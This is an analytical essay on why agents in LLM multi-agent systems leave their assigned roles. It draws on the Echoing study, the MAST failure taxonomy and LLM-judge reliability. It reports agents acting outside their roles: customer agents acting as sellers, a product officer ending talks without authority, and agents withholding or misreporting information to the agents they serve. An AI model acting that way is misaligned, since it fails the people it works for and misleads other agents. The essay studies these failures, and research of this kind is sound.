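Attention and obedience could decline together without one causing the other, and Li, Liu and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis. In their closest test of it, they artificially raised the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its prompt better but did somewhat worse on a general knowledge test. More attention to the prompt evidently helps, but it might help even if something else caused the original lapse.

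*SysBench* (2024), a test of how well models follow system messages, reports a strong correlation between following a system message and the share of attention it receives. Moving the same text from the system message to a user message hardly changed the attention it got. A reviewer agent's role prompt may therefore get little extra attention for being a system message, and the programmer agent's messages may draw attention away from it as they would from any other text.

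Giving an instruction priority doesn't always make a model follow it. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a conversation in which every reply had to begin with the letter "r". An ordinary setup followed this instruction in the first turn but not in the fourth or tenth. A setup that stored the instruction separately and gave it priority also failed in the fourth turn, but followed it again in the tenth. This is only one conversation, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

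### Copying the partner, and oneself

Li, Liu and colleagues found that an agent also drifted towards its partner. A fading prompt alone doesn't explain this, because it should only return the agent to the model's default behaviour. They put the partner's test question to the agent and checked whether it followed the *partner's* instruction, which it had never received. It did so more and more over the rounds. For example, an agent told to write in French might become increasingly joyful if its partner had been told to be joyful.

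Language models are trained to continue text, so a partner's messages can act as examples. By the tenth round of a CAMEL conversation, the programmer, who plays the assistant, has read ten instructions from the trader, and another instruction would naturally come next. This could explain why role flips in CAMEL usually began with the assistant. The two-chatbot experiment shows that agents pick up a partner's style, but it did not test whether they take over a partner's job.

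An agent's own messages can serve as examples too. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret, from a psychology experiment on closeness between people. After the 12th, 24th and 36th themes, the agents answered fourteen questionnaires about personality, relationships, motivation and emotion. Choi and colleagues checked which of the 40 resulting measures changed significantly.

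In the first experiment, without assigned personas, larger models generally changed more. LLaMA 3.1 stayed stable on 23 measures with 8 billion weights, 6 with 70 billion, and 7 with 405 billion. The smaller Mixtral model stayed stable on 27 measures and the larger one on 19, compared with 20 for the smaller Qwen 2 model and 16 for the larger one.

Choi and colleagues think this happened because larger models made up details about their lives and built later answers on them. Smaller models more often declined personal questions by saying they were AIs, or explained the topic in general terms. Much of their stability therefore came from remaining the default assistant, which would be of little use to a developer who wanted them to play a chief executive.

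Assigning a persona had mixed effects on stability. GPT-4o was stable on 5 measures without a persona, 2 with outgoing, goal-oriented personas, and 6 with emotionally sensitive ones. LLaMA 3.1 405B was stable on 7 measures without a persona, 16 with the outgoing personas, and 10 with the sensitive ones.

Failing to find a significant change doesn't prove that nothing changed. Personality is also only loosely related to an agent's job, so a reviewer could become warmer during a long conversation and still find every bug. But an agent's own earlier text could affect its work. Once a reviewer has rewritten a function, its context contains an example of a reviewer writing code, which may make the reviewer more likely to write code again.

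### The echoing study

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) measured role loss on a much larger scale. They studied *echoing*, in which an agent drops its assigned role and mirrors its conversation partner. In three of their four domains, a customer agent deals with a seller of hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. In the fourth, a patient agent consults a doctor agent.

Each agent had its own tools and a private scoring rule. The hotel customer, for example, had a limit of $150 a night and gained a point for every dollar it saved, while the hotel agent gained points for profit and extra services. Shekkizhar and colleagues paired each of 22 customer configurations, built on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with three seller configurations. The 66 pairings produced more than 2,500 conversations, in which each agent normally had up to 12 turns. Many pairs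 ran on two different models, whereas agents in a ChatDev company usually share one.

Some of the lapses were obvious. After a hotel agent quoted $160 for a room, the customer agent replied that it had saved the offer "for you" and asked if it could help with anything else. In another conversation, a supplier had no details about the batteries a customer wanted. The customer, the reasoning model o3, responded by formally proposing to *sell* 100,000 batteries at $3.20 each.

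### How they labelled the conversations

GPT-4o, the LLM judge, read each whole conversation and recorded whether an agent had left its role, which agent, and which message first showed it. The judge had separate instructions for each domain. For hotels, the warning signs included a customer agent writing "We have availability" or confirming its own booking on the hotel's behalf. Shekkizhar and colleagues analysed only successfully completed conversations, 93.2% of the total.

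Human reviewers then labelled 150 of the buyer-and-seller conversations without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts, and agreed with it on 91.1% of them. GPT-4o caught 95.1% of the conversations that the reviewers marked as echoing, and the reviewers confirmed 86.7% of the ones it flagged. The reviewers used the same written criteria as GPT-4o, so their agreement shows that it applied the definition much as people would, but not that the definition is right. The sample also aimed for equal numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations, so for models that rarely echo, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged cases than they did here.

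The measured rate of echoing depends considerably on which model judges the conversations. On another sample, GPT-4o flagged echoing in 28.0% of conversations, while three other models flagged it in 38.3% to 46.2%. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that their published rates may be too low. They may well be right, but they checked only GPT-4o against the human reviewers, so the other judges might have flagged echoing where there was none.

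### How often agents echoed

In the buyer-and-seller domains, echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70% depending on the model. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest rates, 64% to 73%. GPT-5 ranged from 2% to 10% and GPT-4.1 from 5% to 13%. GPT-4o varied much more by domain, with 58% in car sales, 25% in hotel bookings and 17% in the supply chain. The two Llama 3.1 models averaged 11.5% and 9.1%, lower than the rates of many larger models. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

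Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, reduced echoing only from 37.7% to 32.8% of conversations, and the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. More explicit role prompts gave modest improvements in some models. One version told the agent playing the hotel customer that it represented only the customer's interests and wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue, but Gemini-2.5-Flash kept echoing at much the same rate.

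Echoing was rarer in the medical domain. GPT-5 echoed in 2% of conversations, Gemini-2.5 models in 15% to 18%, and Llama-3.1-8B in 30%, while the remaining models did not echo. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's authority might keep the roles apart. They also say echoing is harder to judge there, because patients and doctors legitimately share information. In one case, though, the agent playing the patient interpreted its own blood sugar readings and addressed the doctor as if the doctor were the patient.

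Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average (median 8). Shekkizhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the risk grows with conversation length, and they mention fading attention as a possible reason. But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so the lapse usually came near the end, when the agents were closing the deal. In several of the printed examples, the customer agent confirms a booking, which is the hotel agent's job. The stage of the sale may therefore matter as much as the number of turns. An experiment could separate the two by having the agents discuss something else for several turns before they bargain.

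GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 echoed least often, but when they did, it was around turn 3 or 4. A gradual loss of the prompt's influence doesn't explain these early lapses well.

Success rates would not show any of this, because the deals still went through. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that echoing can leave a customer with worse terms, though in one car sale it led to better ones. The seller asked $35,500 and offered a backup camera for another $500. The customer slipped into the seller's role and said it could include the camera for $35,000 in total. The seller agreed, which saved the customer $1,000.

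### A helpful assistant in the customer's seat

The same study proposes a deeper cause than length. Chat models are trained as helpful assistants, so they get far more practice at being the booking agent than at being the guest. A customer agent's role prompt tells it to want something. When its partner writes "Would you like to proceed?", the model has to answer as the person receiving help, although offering help is the more familiar pattern. By the same reasoning, a model in CAMEL's user position might start following instructions once its partner issued any.

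Customer agents accounted for more of the echoing than sellers did, which fits this explanation. But the customer agents used a wide range of models, while the sellers used three that Shekkizhar and colleagues chose partly because those models echoed little. Running the same models equally often on both sides would be a better test.

The models' written reasoning also hints at the cause. After one booking, a Gemini-2.5-Pro customer agent reasoned that "the user wouldn't care about my utility score", apparently referring to the hotel agent. It seems to have treated its bargaining partner as the person it was there to serve. Shekkizhar and colleagues caution that such reasoning often justifies a decision after the fact, so it is weak evidence.

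Assistant training is still only a conjectured cause. The low rates of the Llama models suggest that differences in training matter, but these models also differ from the others in many other respects. A direct test would train two versions of one model, one of them with many conversations in which it plays the customer, and compare how often each echoes. Assistant training also can't fully explain the flips in CAMEL, because they typically started with the assistant, the agent whose role best matched its training. Imitation of the partner better explains why the assistant flipped first, and training could explain why the user agent then obeyed.

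### From hotel bookings to code review

Shekkizhar and colleagues distinguish their setting from systems such as MetaGPT and AgentVerse, where agents work towards a shared goal and may share information. Buyers and sellers have partly opposed interests, so the study's echoing rates can't serve as estimates for software teams. The lower rates in the medical domain suggest that cooperative work might produce less echoing.

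The workflow also limits how much an agent can imitate. ChatDev limits conversations to ten rounds and starts a new dialogue in each phase, so many of them may end before the point at which echoing typically began in the sales study. MetaGPT's agents have less dialogue to imitate because they rely on documents.

Researchers could test the assistant-training explanation in ChatDev. If it is right, instructor agents should leave their roles more often than assistant agents, because giving orders is further from their training. For example, a chief executive would start writing the design, or a reviewer would start fixing the code. If imitation matters more, programmers should also start giving orders, especially in long conversations.

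Such lapses would be harder to count in a software company than in a hotel. A guest that writes "We look forward to welcoming you" is clearly speaking as the hotel, but reviewers and programmers use the same vocabulary. Suppose a programmer writes "The function now checks the diagonals correctly," and the reviewer replies "Yes, the function now checks the diagonals correctly." The reviewer may have checked the code or only repeated the programmer's claim. In either case, ChatDev could count the reply as agreement and end the review.

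## How often agents disobey their roles

Counting lapses like these requires reading what the agents wrote. Cemri and colleagues did this for ChatDev, MetaGPT and several other systems, and built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) from what they found. MAST lists 14 *failure modes*, or recurring ways for a run to go wrong, including disobeying a role.

### Building MAST

Six experts began by reading 150 *traces*, the full logs of single runs, from five systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts used grounded theory, which starts without hypotheses and builds its categories from the material. They described each failure, compared it with earlier ones, and stopped when they found nothing new.

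Three annotators then checked whether the categories meant the same thing to different people. In each of three rounds they labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The annotators averaged 0.88 in the final rounds. By the end they had spent about ten hours settling disagreements, so people who know only the written definitions might agree less. On two systems that had played no part in writing the definitions, κ was 0.79.

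To label far more runs than people could read, Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model each trace, the definitions of the failure modes and some examples labelled by people. The model marked each failure mode as present or absent. This LLM judge agreed with the human experts on 94% of labels (κ = 0.77). Without the examples, κ was 0.58.

Much of the judge's 94% agreement could be due to chance, because most failure modes are absent from most runs. Solving the formula for p_e, the agreement expected by chance, gives about 74%. Cemri and colleagues still found the judge good enough to use on 1,642 traces from seven systems.

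### What counts as disobeying a role

In MAST, an agent disobeys its role (failure mode 1.2) when it doesn't keep to the role's responsibilities and limits, which can lead it to behave like another agent. *ASCon* (2026), which presents a model for tracing failures to particular agents, gives the example of a code-writing agent that starts criticising other agents' work, which is the critic's job. Disobeying the task is a separate failure mode. A programmer agent that writes JavaScript when the task calls for Python disobeys the task but is still acting within its role.

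In a less obvious case, ChatDev's product officer ended a conversation without the chief executive's agreement. Cemri and colleagues report that it closed discussions before the two agents had fully dealt with the product's constraints. They count this as disobeying a role because they regard the chief executive as the superior agent.

It is hard to tell which instruction the product officer disobeyed. In ChatDev, either agent in a dialogue can mark the work as complete. Cemri and colleagues print the original prompts for five roles, but not for the product officer. The chief executive's prompt describes it as a leader and decision-maker, but also tells it to help its partner by writing a solution to the partner's instructions. None of the five prompts gives anyone the authority to end a conversation, which appears only in the chief executive's revised prompt. The product officer seems to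 have broken an unwritten rule that people would expect in a company. Its conduct would also fit another MAST mode, premature termination.

The other case comes from HyperAgent, a bug-fixing system in which a Planner assigns work, a Navigator searches the code, an Editor changes it and an Executor runs it. In one run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agents had to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a Python charting library. The Navigator found the relevant code for a slider and a button. In its internal reasoning, it worked out a possible fix, a function that updates the slider and redraws the figure. It sent the Planner the code it had found but left out the fix.

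Cemri and colleagues label this run as both disobeying a role and withholding information, but the two criticisms are in tension. If the Navigator had kept strictly to searching, it would have had no fix to withhold, and if it had reported the fix, it would have gone further outside its role. Anyone who saw only its message to the Planner would have thought it was keeping fully to its role. Cemri and colleagues describe thinking about solutions as "not required", but the Navigator's prompt may not have forbidden it.

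The Navigator may have sent code simply because the Planner asked for it. The printed excerpt shows no sign that the Navigator was protecting its work from the Planner.

Two similar HyperAgent runs received different labels. In one, a Navigator working on a different Matplotlib bug again did not share a proposed solution. Cemri and colleagues label that run as role disobedience, together with repeated steps and a conversation reset, but not as withholding. In the other, a Navigator working on a bug in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, wrote out a full correction in its internal reasoning but sent the Planner only the location of the problem and the existing code. Cemri and colleagues label this a mismatch between reasoning and action and do not mention the role. They may have picked each example to illustrate certain modes rather than to list every fault in the run. But if annotators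 can reasonably assign the same behaviour to different modes, the count for role disobedience depends partly on which mode they choose.

### What the 1.5% measures

Role disobedience makes up 1.5% of the failures recorded in the 1,642 traces. It is the second-rarest failure mode, much less common than disobeying the task (11.8%) or repeating steps (15.7%).

The figure is easy to misread as 1.5% of runs. A single run can contain several failure modes, so the share of runs with role disobedience is higher:

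share of runs = share of failures × average number of failure modes per run.

Role disobedience makes up 1.5% of failures, but the share of runs it affects depends on the number of failures per run. If 100 runs contain 300 failures, for example, 1.5% of the failures is 4.5 cases. The judge marks each failure mode at most once per run, so these cases fall in 4.5% of the runs. The conversion can only be rough without the total number of failures behind the 1.5%. Cemri and colleagues give averages for AG2, a framework for building agent conversations, which they ran with GPT-4o. It had about 2.2 failures per run on school mathematics and 3.1 on olympiad problems. If these averages held for the whole collection, role disobedience would occur in 3% to 5% of runs.

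The percentages have also changed between versions of the study. A diagram of the method in the October 2025 version still shows an earlier set, in which role disobedience makes up 1.57% of failures. All fourteen percentages in that diagram fit a total of 382 failures, six of them role disobedience. That share has hardly changed since, but others have; incorrect verification, for example, fell from 13.6% to 9.1%. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' work against written contracts, leaves out the frequencies of individual modes to avoid mixing figures from different versions.

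*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) should not count as an independent replication of MAST's rate of role disobedience. It reports a rate of 1.5% in its own traces, from agents that investigate faults, but that figure and its percentages for the other failure modes all match MAST's to the decimal. Two separate samples are unlikely to agree so closely.

### A weak model and a loose workflow

An average over seven systems hides large differences. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the much smaller CodeLlama-7B, with 100 runs for each combination. The table gives their counts for disobeying the role and the task, and the average number of failure modes per run, calculated from their full list.

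| Model and system | Runs with role disobedience (of 100) | Runs with task disobedience (of 100) | Failure modes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in ChatDev | 4 | 35 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in MetaGPT | 1 | 12 | 2.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B in ChatDev | 45 | 76 | 8.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B in MetaGPT | 12 | 94 | 5.8 |

In both systems, role disobedience was more than ten times as common with CodeLlama as with Qwen. The two models differ in both training and size, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. CodeLlama's role violations were probably part of a general breakdown, because it also failed at nearly everything else. In ChatDev, it repeated steps in 97 of 100 runs and failed to recognise when to stop, also in 97. These results show no sign that the agents developed purposes of their own. If anything, an agent that starts behaving like its colleague has become more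 like it, and so fails the first of the three tests for durable functional divergence.

Role disobedience also depended on the workflow. With CodeLlama, it occurred in 45 ChatDev runs and 12 MetaGPT runs. With Qwen, it occurred in 4 and 1, but a difference between such small counts could easily be due to chance.

With CodeLlama, MetaGPT's agents mostly stayed in their roles, but they disobeyed the *task*, ignoring what the client wanted, in more runs than ChatDev's agents did (94 against 76). This suggests that, at least with this model, MetaGPT's role adherence doesn't come from following instructions better in general. It fits MetaGPT's document-based workflow, in which an Architect fulfills its role by writing a design, even a useless one.

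Cemri and colleagues counted fewer role violations in MetaGPT than in ChatDev, but ChatDev's open conversations give its agents more opportunities to leave their roles. Because the study did not count those opportunities, its results do not show that MetaGPT's agents are more likely to stay in role when they could leave it. Testing that would require dividing each system's violations by the number of messages in which an agent could have committed one.

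The headline rate also depends on the mix of models. The four combinations contain 62 runs with role disobedience, 57 of them with CodeLlama. These 62 runs are 3.8% of the 1,642 traces. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* is a copy of the data with only 1,242 labelled traces. The difference of 400 is exactly the number of open-model runs, so the copy probably leaves them out. If so, a rate computed from the copy could be quite different, even though the same judge assigned the labels.

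### How far to trust the judge

A judge that is reliable on average can still be poor at recognising a rare failure mode. Cemri and colleagues give a single κ for all 14 modes, and their released set of human-labelled traces has only 21 runs. If role disobedience occurs in about 4% of runs, we would expect about one case in that set. The κ of 0.77 therefore reflects almost entirely how well o1 recognised other failures.

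False alarms matter more when the true failure rate is low. In the validation, the judge found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people confirmed 83% of the ones it marked. So for every 100 failures that people marked, the judge found 77, missed 23 and added about 15 false alarms. Those 38 errors are 6% of all the labels, so there were about 640 labels for every 100 marked failures, including 540 for cases where people had marked no failure. The judge raised a false alarm in just under 3% of those 540 cases.

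If the judge wrongly flagged role disobedience at this average rate, it would report about three cases in 100 runs with no violations, close to the four it reported for Qwen in ChatDev. The false-alarm rate for role disobedience may well be lower, since Qwen in MetaGPT had only one case. But the counts for Qwen are too small to separate real violations from the judge's mistakes. The 45 cases for CodeLlama are far too many for false alarms at this rate to explain.

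Elsewhere in the same study, the results for role disobedience range from none to nearly everywhere. When Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs, they reported 0% for both groups in both ChatDev and MetaGPT. The percentages in this comparison fit samples of 30 runs per system, with 10 successes and 20 failures for ChatDev and 12 and 18 for MetaGPT, which also match the study's reported success rates. Finding no cases in 60 runs is unsurprising for a rare failure. Even if the true rate were 5%, about one in twenty samples of that size would contain no cases.

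Cemri and colleagues also tested changes to ChatDev, and before any change the judge recorded 84 cases of role disobedience. They do not give the number of runs. This result, at the other extreme, is harder to accept because most failure modes in the sample have similar counts. Twelve of the 14 lie between 80 and 88, including loss of conversation history at 83 and conversation resets and premature termination at 84 each.

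Given these counts, it seems more likely that the judge marked nearly every mode in the same 80 or so runs than that almost every kind of failure, from forgetting the conversation to taking over another agent's job, happened about equally often. *MAD*, the released dataset of labelled traces, contains at least one run of this kind, a ChatDev run on GPT-4o with nine of the first twelve modes marked as present. The next run has none of them. The first run's marks include ignored peer input, although the comparison of successful and failed runs gives 0% for that mode in ChatDev.

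The judge doesn't always label runs in this all-or-nothing way. For Qwen in ChatDev, it recorded repeated steps in 96 runs but a loss of history in only one. Perhaps the judge's instructions or examples differed in the intervention study, but Cemri and colleagues do not explain the flat counts. Until someone does, the 84 cases should not be used to estimate how often ChatDev's agents disobey their roles.

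Changes in these counts are also hard to interpret. After Cemri and colleagues rewrote ChatDev's prompts, role disobedience fell from 84 to 73, but most other counts also fell by about ten. This could mean that every kind of behaviour improved, or that the judge gave its blanket verdict to fewer runs. The second possibility deserves attention because a rewritten prompt for AG2 left role disobedience at 104 and raised most other counts, even though the agents solved more of the problems.

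Using a newer judge doesn't remove the difficulty. *MASIF* (2026) relabelled 1,048 of the MAST traces with Gemini 3.1 Pro, looking for what it calls implicit failures. Two people then checked a sample of 45 traces, some from another system, and found 21 failures that the judge had missed. Both people had independently found only five of these, so human readers are not a fully reliable standard either.

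Judges can also agree that a run failed but disagree about how it failed. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a system replied that its tools could not determine a politician's country. One judge model classified this as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact. Judges are likely to disagree in similar ways about role disobedience, because they must decide both what an agent did and whose job it was.

### Counts on newer models

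All the models in the MAST study date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a lot since. Researchers have applied MAST to newer models, but mostly to study questions other than how often agents disobey their roles.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* labelled 310 traces of agents that deal with faults in computer systems. The agents ran on Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. In their account of the same work, Cemri, Pan and Stoica report 2.6 failure modes per trace for Gemini-3-Flash and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. They describe Gemini-3-Flash's failures as isolated and GPT-OSS-120B's as a cascade in which one small mismatch sets off others. If role disobedience follows the same pattern, a stronger model would disobey its role less often partly because it makes fewer of the errors that lead to disobedience, but totals per trace cannot show whether that is so.

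*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies when an agent should consult a stronger model. The failures it reports on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software bugs, were often in verification. Ignored input from other agents was also prominent if something other than the agent decided when to consult. The paper notes that several coordination failures can occur only if agents communicate, so failure profiles depend on how much communication a system allows. Likewise, a low rate of role disobedience would mean little in a system where an agent works alone, because it has no colleague whose job it could take over.

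*MAADBench* (2026) labels failures without an LLM judge. It gives agents puzzles in which a program can check each action, then converts the resulting error codes into MAST modes by fixed rules. If an agent fails to make a required tool call, for example, the program records that it disobeyed the task. Across five models, the most common failures were reasoning errors and the spread of earlier errors, two categories that the benchmark adds to MAST. Fixed rules make the labels repeatable, but many role violations do not produce an error code. For example, a program can detect that a reviewer has edited a file it may only read, but would have much more trouble detecting that a reviewer has started making the product officer's decisions in conversation.

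*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), a follow-up from the MAST project, replaces the single list for every system with AdaMAST, a method that derives failure codes from a system's own traces and has a separate group of codes for particular roles. It accepts a set of codes only if independent annotators apply them consistently to traces not used to write them. This should suit role violations better than a general definition. AgentVerse, for instance, requires its code reviewers to write corrected code, which would be a violation in a system where reviewers may only comment.

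None of these results gives a current rate for ChatDev or MetaGPT. The sharp drop from CodeLlama to Qwen makes it plausible that 2026 models disobey their roles less often than the models in the MAST study. Running both systems on a 2026 model, with people checking every case the judge marks, would settle this with fairly little work. At a few cases per hundred runs, the checking would be quick, but people would also have to read some unmarked runs to find cases the judge missed.

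### Bad design or weak instruction following?

Cemri and colleagues classify role disobedience under "system design issues". They accept that disobeying a role or a task can look like a general weakness at following instructions, but name three deeper causes: poorly designed roles and workflow, unclear user requests, and limits of the underlying model. In their view, a well-designed system should reduce the effect of the last two. They conjecture that better models alone won't remove the failures in MAST, and compare agent systems to human organisations in which capable people fail because the structure is flawed.

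Cemri and colleagues classified 44.2% of failures as system design issues. This figure is the sum of the failure modes they assigned to that category, so it partly reflects their decision to treat those modes as design problems. If they had classified role and task disobedience as weak instruction following, the same labels would have produced a lower figure for design and a higher one for the model.

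Their more direct evidence is that design changes can help even when the model stays the same. For example, clearer role prompts raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4 percentage points. This shows that the design was worth improving, but not that it caused the earlier lapses, because a model that follows instructions poorly may also do better with clearer ones.

Another example from Cemri and colleagues fits either explanation. They asked ChatDev for a version of Wordle, a game in which players guess a five-letter word, and it wrote a program that used a fixed list of words. When they asked for a version without a fixed word bank, ChatDev again used a fixed list and introduced new errors. Cemri and colleagues blame the way ChatDev interprets specifications, but the second request was explicit, so the programmer agent may have failed to follow it. Checking the prompt the programmer received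 would help, because the workflow would be at fault if the client's condition was missing, and the model would be the more likely cause if it was there.

The counts for the open models are strong evidence that the choice of model affects how often agents violate their roles, and good evidence that the workflow does too. Replacing CodeLlama with Qwen removed more than 90% of the violations in each system. With CodeLlama, replacing ChatDev with MetaGPT removed 33 violations, almost three quarters of the total. With Qwen, the same change removed only three, because the stronger model left fewer violations for the workflow to prevent.

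With stronger models, the number of failures in the broader category of design issues also varies with both the model and the system. Within MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer of these failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Cemri and colleagues suggest that better instruction following may be one reason. With GPT-4o in both systems, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev. Cemri and colleagues credit MetaGPT's standard operating procedures with keeping its agents to their tasks and roles. These figures cover many kinds of failure, so they are only indirect evidence about role adherence.

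*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the design view some further support. In its forecasting experiments, agents failed differently depending on how they were organised. When agents criticised one another's forecasts, a correct minority view could disappear, while agents working in sequence could become confident without checking the evidence they had received. The paper concludes that predicting a system's likely failures from its configuration alone appears feasible. However, its case studies concern communication and verification, and an arrangement that predictably hides a minority view may not affect roles predictably. *MAESTRO* found that models also have characteristic ways of failing, and that the architecture shapes what happens to their errors.

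MAST labels describe what went wrong but not where it started, so they cannot settle the dispute on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failures to where they entered a run. Each common MAST mode had 4 to 11 kinds of origin, defined by the phase of the work and the part of the system involved. Faulty reasoning about the state of the task was among the three most frequent origins for all ten modes examined. An agent that takes over another agent's job might therefore have misunderstood its role or wrongly concluded that the other agent had already finished.

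Some failures start outside the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined a dataset with 25 such runs of Magentic-One, one of the seven systems in the MAST study. In each run, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the agent in charge, and the experiment script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's existing labels attributed 4 of these failures to the agent in charge and 21 to other agents.

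Adding the missing rule to the prompt can show whether role disobedience comes from the omission or from weak instruction following. The product officer's prompt could state that only the chief executive may end their conversation. If the officer then stopped ending it, the missing rule would explain the earlier lapse, but if the officer kept ending it, weak instruction following would be the better explanation. For this test, the program would still have to let the officer end the conversation. Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev so that only superior agents could end conversations. If the program enforces that restriction, the change can't show whether the officer would have obeyed a written rule.

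## When agents ignore or withhold information from each other

An agent can do its own job and still fail other agents by ignoring what they tell it or by not telling them something they need. MAST has a failure mode for each. *Ignored peer input* (failure mode 2.5) means that an agent disregards another agent's input or recommendations, or doesn't consider them adequately. *Information withholding* (failure mode 2.4) means that an agent doesn't share information it has that could affect other agents' decisions. Neither definition requires a motive, so leaving such information out by accident also counts as withholding it.

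### The painter problem

Cemri and colleagues illustrate ignored input with a school maths problem. A painter has to paint 12 rooms, each taking 7 hours, and has finished 5. The remaining 7 rooms will take 49 hours.

One agent correctly worked out that 49 hours remained, but then subtracted 35 hours for the finished rooms, which it had already excluded, and answered 14. It then received another agent's solution, 84 − (7 × 5) = 49, with a request to check the reasoning step by step. It claimed to have found a calculation error because the last step should have been 84 − 35 = 49, which is the same calculation. It also wrote that the other agent had correctly concluded that 49 hours remained, and rated its confidence in its review at 10 out of 10. In its final message, it referred to the other agents' "correct solutions and feedback" but still submitted 14.

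The agent had clearly received the right answer, since it repeated that answer and agreed with it, but it didn't notice that the answer contradicted its own. Its context still contained its worked solution ending in 14, and it may have continued from that text.

Departmental loyalty is an unlikely explanation here. The example comes from Multi-Agent Peer Review, which is not a software-company system, and no agent in it had a separate function. They all solved the problem and reviewed one another's solutions.

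### The failed login

The example of withholding comes from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A supervisor agent holds the user's personal details, and each app has its own agent that can read the app's documentation. The supervisor told the phone app's agent to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username was the account's phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and got an error. It then told the supervisor that the credentials were incorrect and asked for the right ones, without mentioning that it needed a phone number. The logins kept failing, and the task failed too.

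The supervisor had access to the user's contact details but had not seen the documentation, so one more sentence from the phone agent would probably have solved the problem. The phone agent otherwise kept to its role, since it was instructed to ask the supervisor whenever something was unclear. Cemri and colleagues also fault the supervisor for not asking what was wrong. "Withholding" may be too strong a word, because the phone agent used the email address after reading the documentation and so may have overlooked the detail itself.

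### How often it happens

In the full collection, ignored input makes up 1.9% of recorded failures and withholding about 0.8%. In the earlier breakdown of 382 failures, ignored input made up 4.71% (18 cases) and withholding 6.02% (23 cases). Both the rates and which failure is more common therefore depend on the sample.

The runs on open models give counts per 100 runs.

| Model and system | Ignored peer input | Withholding | Lost conversation history |
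|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in ChatDev | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in MetaGPT | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-7B in ChatDev | 42 | 2 | 46 |
| CodeLlama-7B in MetaGPT | 40 | 0 | 23 |

The weaker model did much worse on ignored input, as it did on role disobedience. With CodeLlama, role disobedience was far rarer in MetaGPT than in ChatDev, but ignored input was almost equally common in both. With Qwen, ignored input was more common in MetaGPT. MetaGPT's documents seem to keep agents at their own jobs without ensuring that they use one another's work. For example, an Engineer can ignore the Architect by writing code that departs from the design, even if the two never talk.

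Cemri and colleagues describe withholding information as a likely "fatal" failure because they found it almost exclusively in unsuccessful runs. In their comparison of ChatDev and MetaGPT, however, the percentages for withholding work out to one unsuccessful run in each system, and two cases are too few to show that it is especially harmful.

Withholding can be much more common outside software-company systems. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied MAST's labels to small models on three sets of tasks, including ones in which agents hold private facts. Before training, the judge marked withholding in 18.5% of conversations. Training the models to collaborate made ignored input less frequent but barely changed withholding, at 18.7%. The paper cautions that the judge labels whole conversations and does not count the private facts agents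 disclose, so agents could share more facts without changing the label.

The same label can also mean different things in different papers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes failure mode 2.4 as agents interpreting the same target differently, which can happen even if no agent withholds anything. When agents serve different people, as in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), withholding information is not always a failure, because some of it should stay private.

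### What the correlations can show

Cemri and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each pair of failure modes, where 1 means that two modes always occur in the same runs and 0 means that they are unrelated. Ignored input has a correlation of −0.008 with role disobedience. Its strongest correlation is with loss of conversation history, at 0.21, which is still weak. If these two failures each occurred in 10% of runs, a correlation of 0.21 would mean that about 3 runs in 100 had both, compared with 1 in 100 by chance.

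This pattern fits lapses of attention or context better than loyalty to a role. An agent that has lost part of a conversation can't use what its colleagues wrote there, whereas a loyal reviewer would remember the programmer's argument and override it. If loyalty were the cause, agents that ignored input would also keep to their roles, so ignored input should be rarer in runs with role disobedience, but the correlation between the two is almost exactly zero.

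However, the correlations can't settle the question. MAST's labels apply to whole runs, so in a run with both labels, one agent may have lost the history while a different one ignored another agent. Cemri and colleagues also warn that withholding, ignoring and losing information can look alike in a trace, and that an LLM judge may confuse failure modes with similar symptoms. A single lapse could therefore receive two labels.

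The near-zero correlation between ignored input and role disobedience could also come from how the judge labels failures. In the test of changes to ChatDev, the judge seemed to mark nearly every failure mode in the same runs. The two exceptions were ignored input, with 29 cases, and missing or incomplete verification, with 40. These two modes also have near-zero correlations with most of the others. If the judge tended to leave them out when it marked everything else, ignored input would appear unrelated to role disobedience whatever the agents did.

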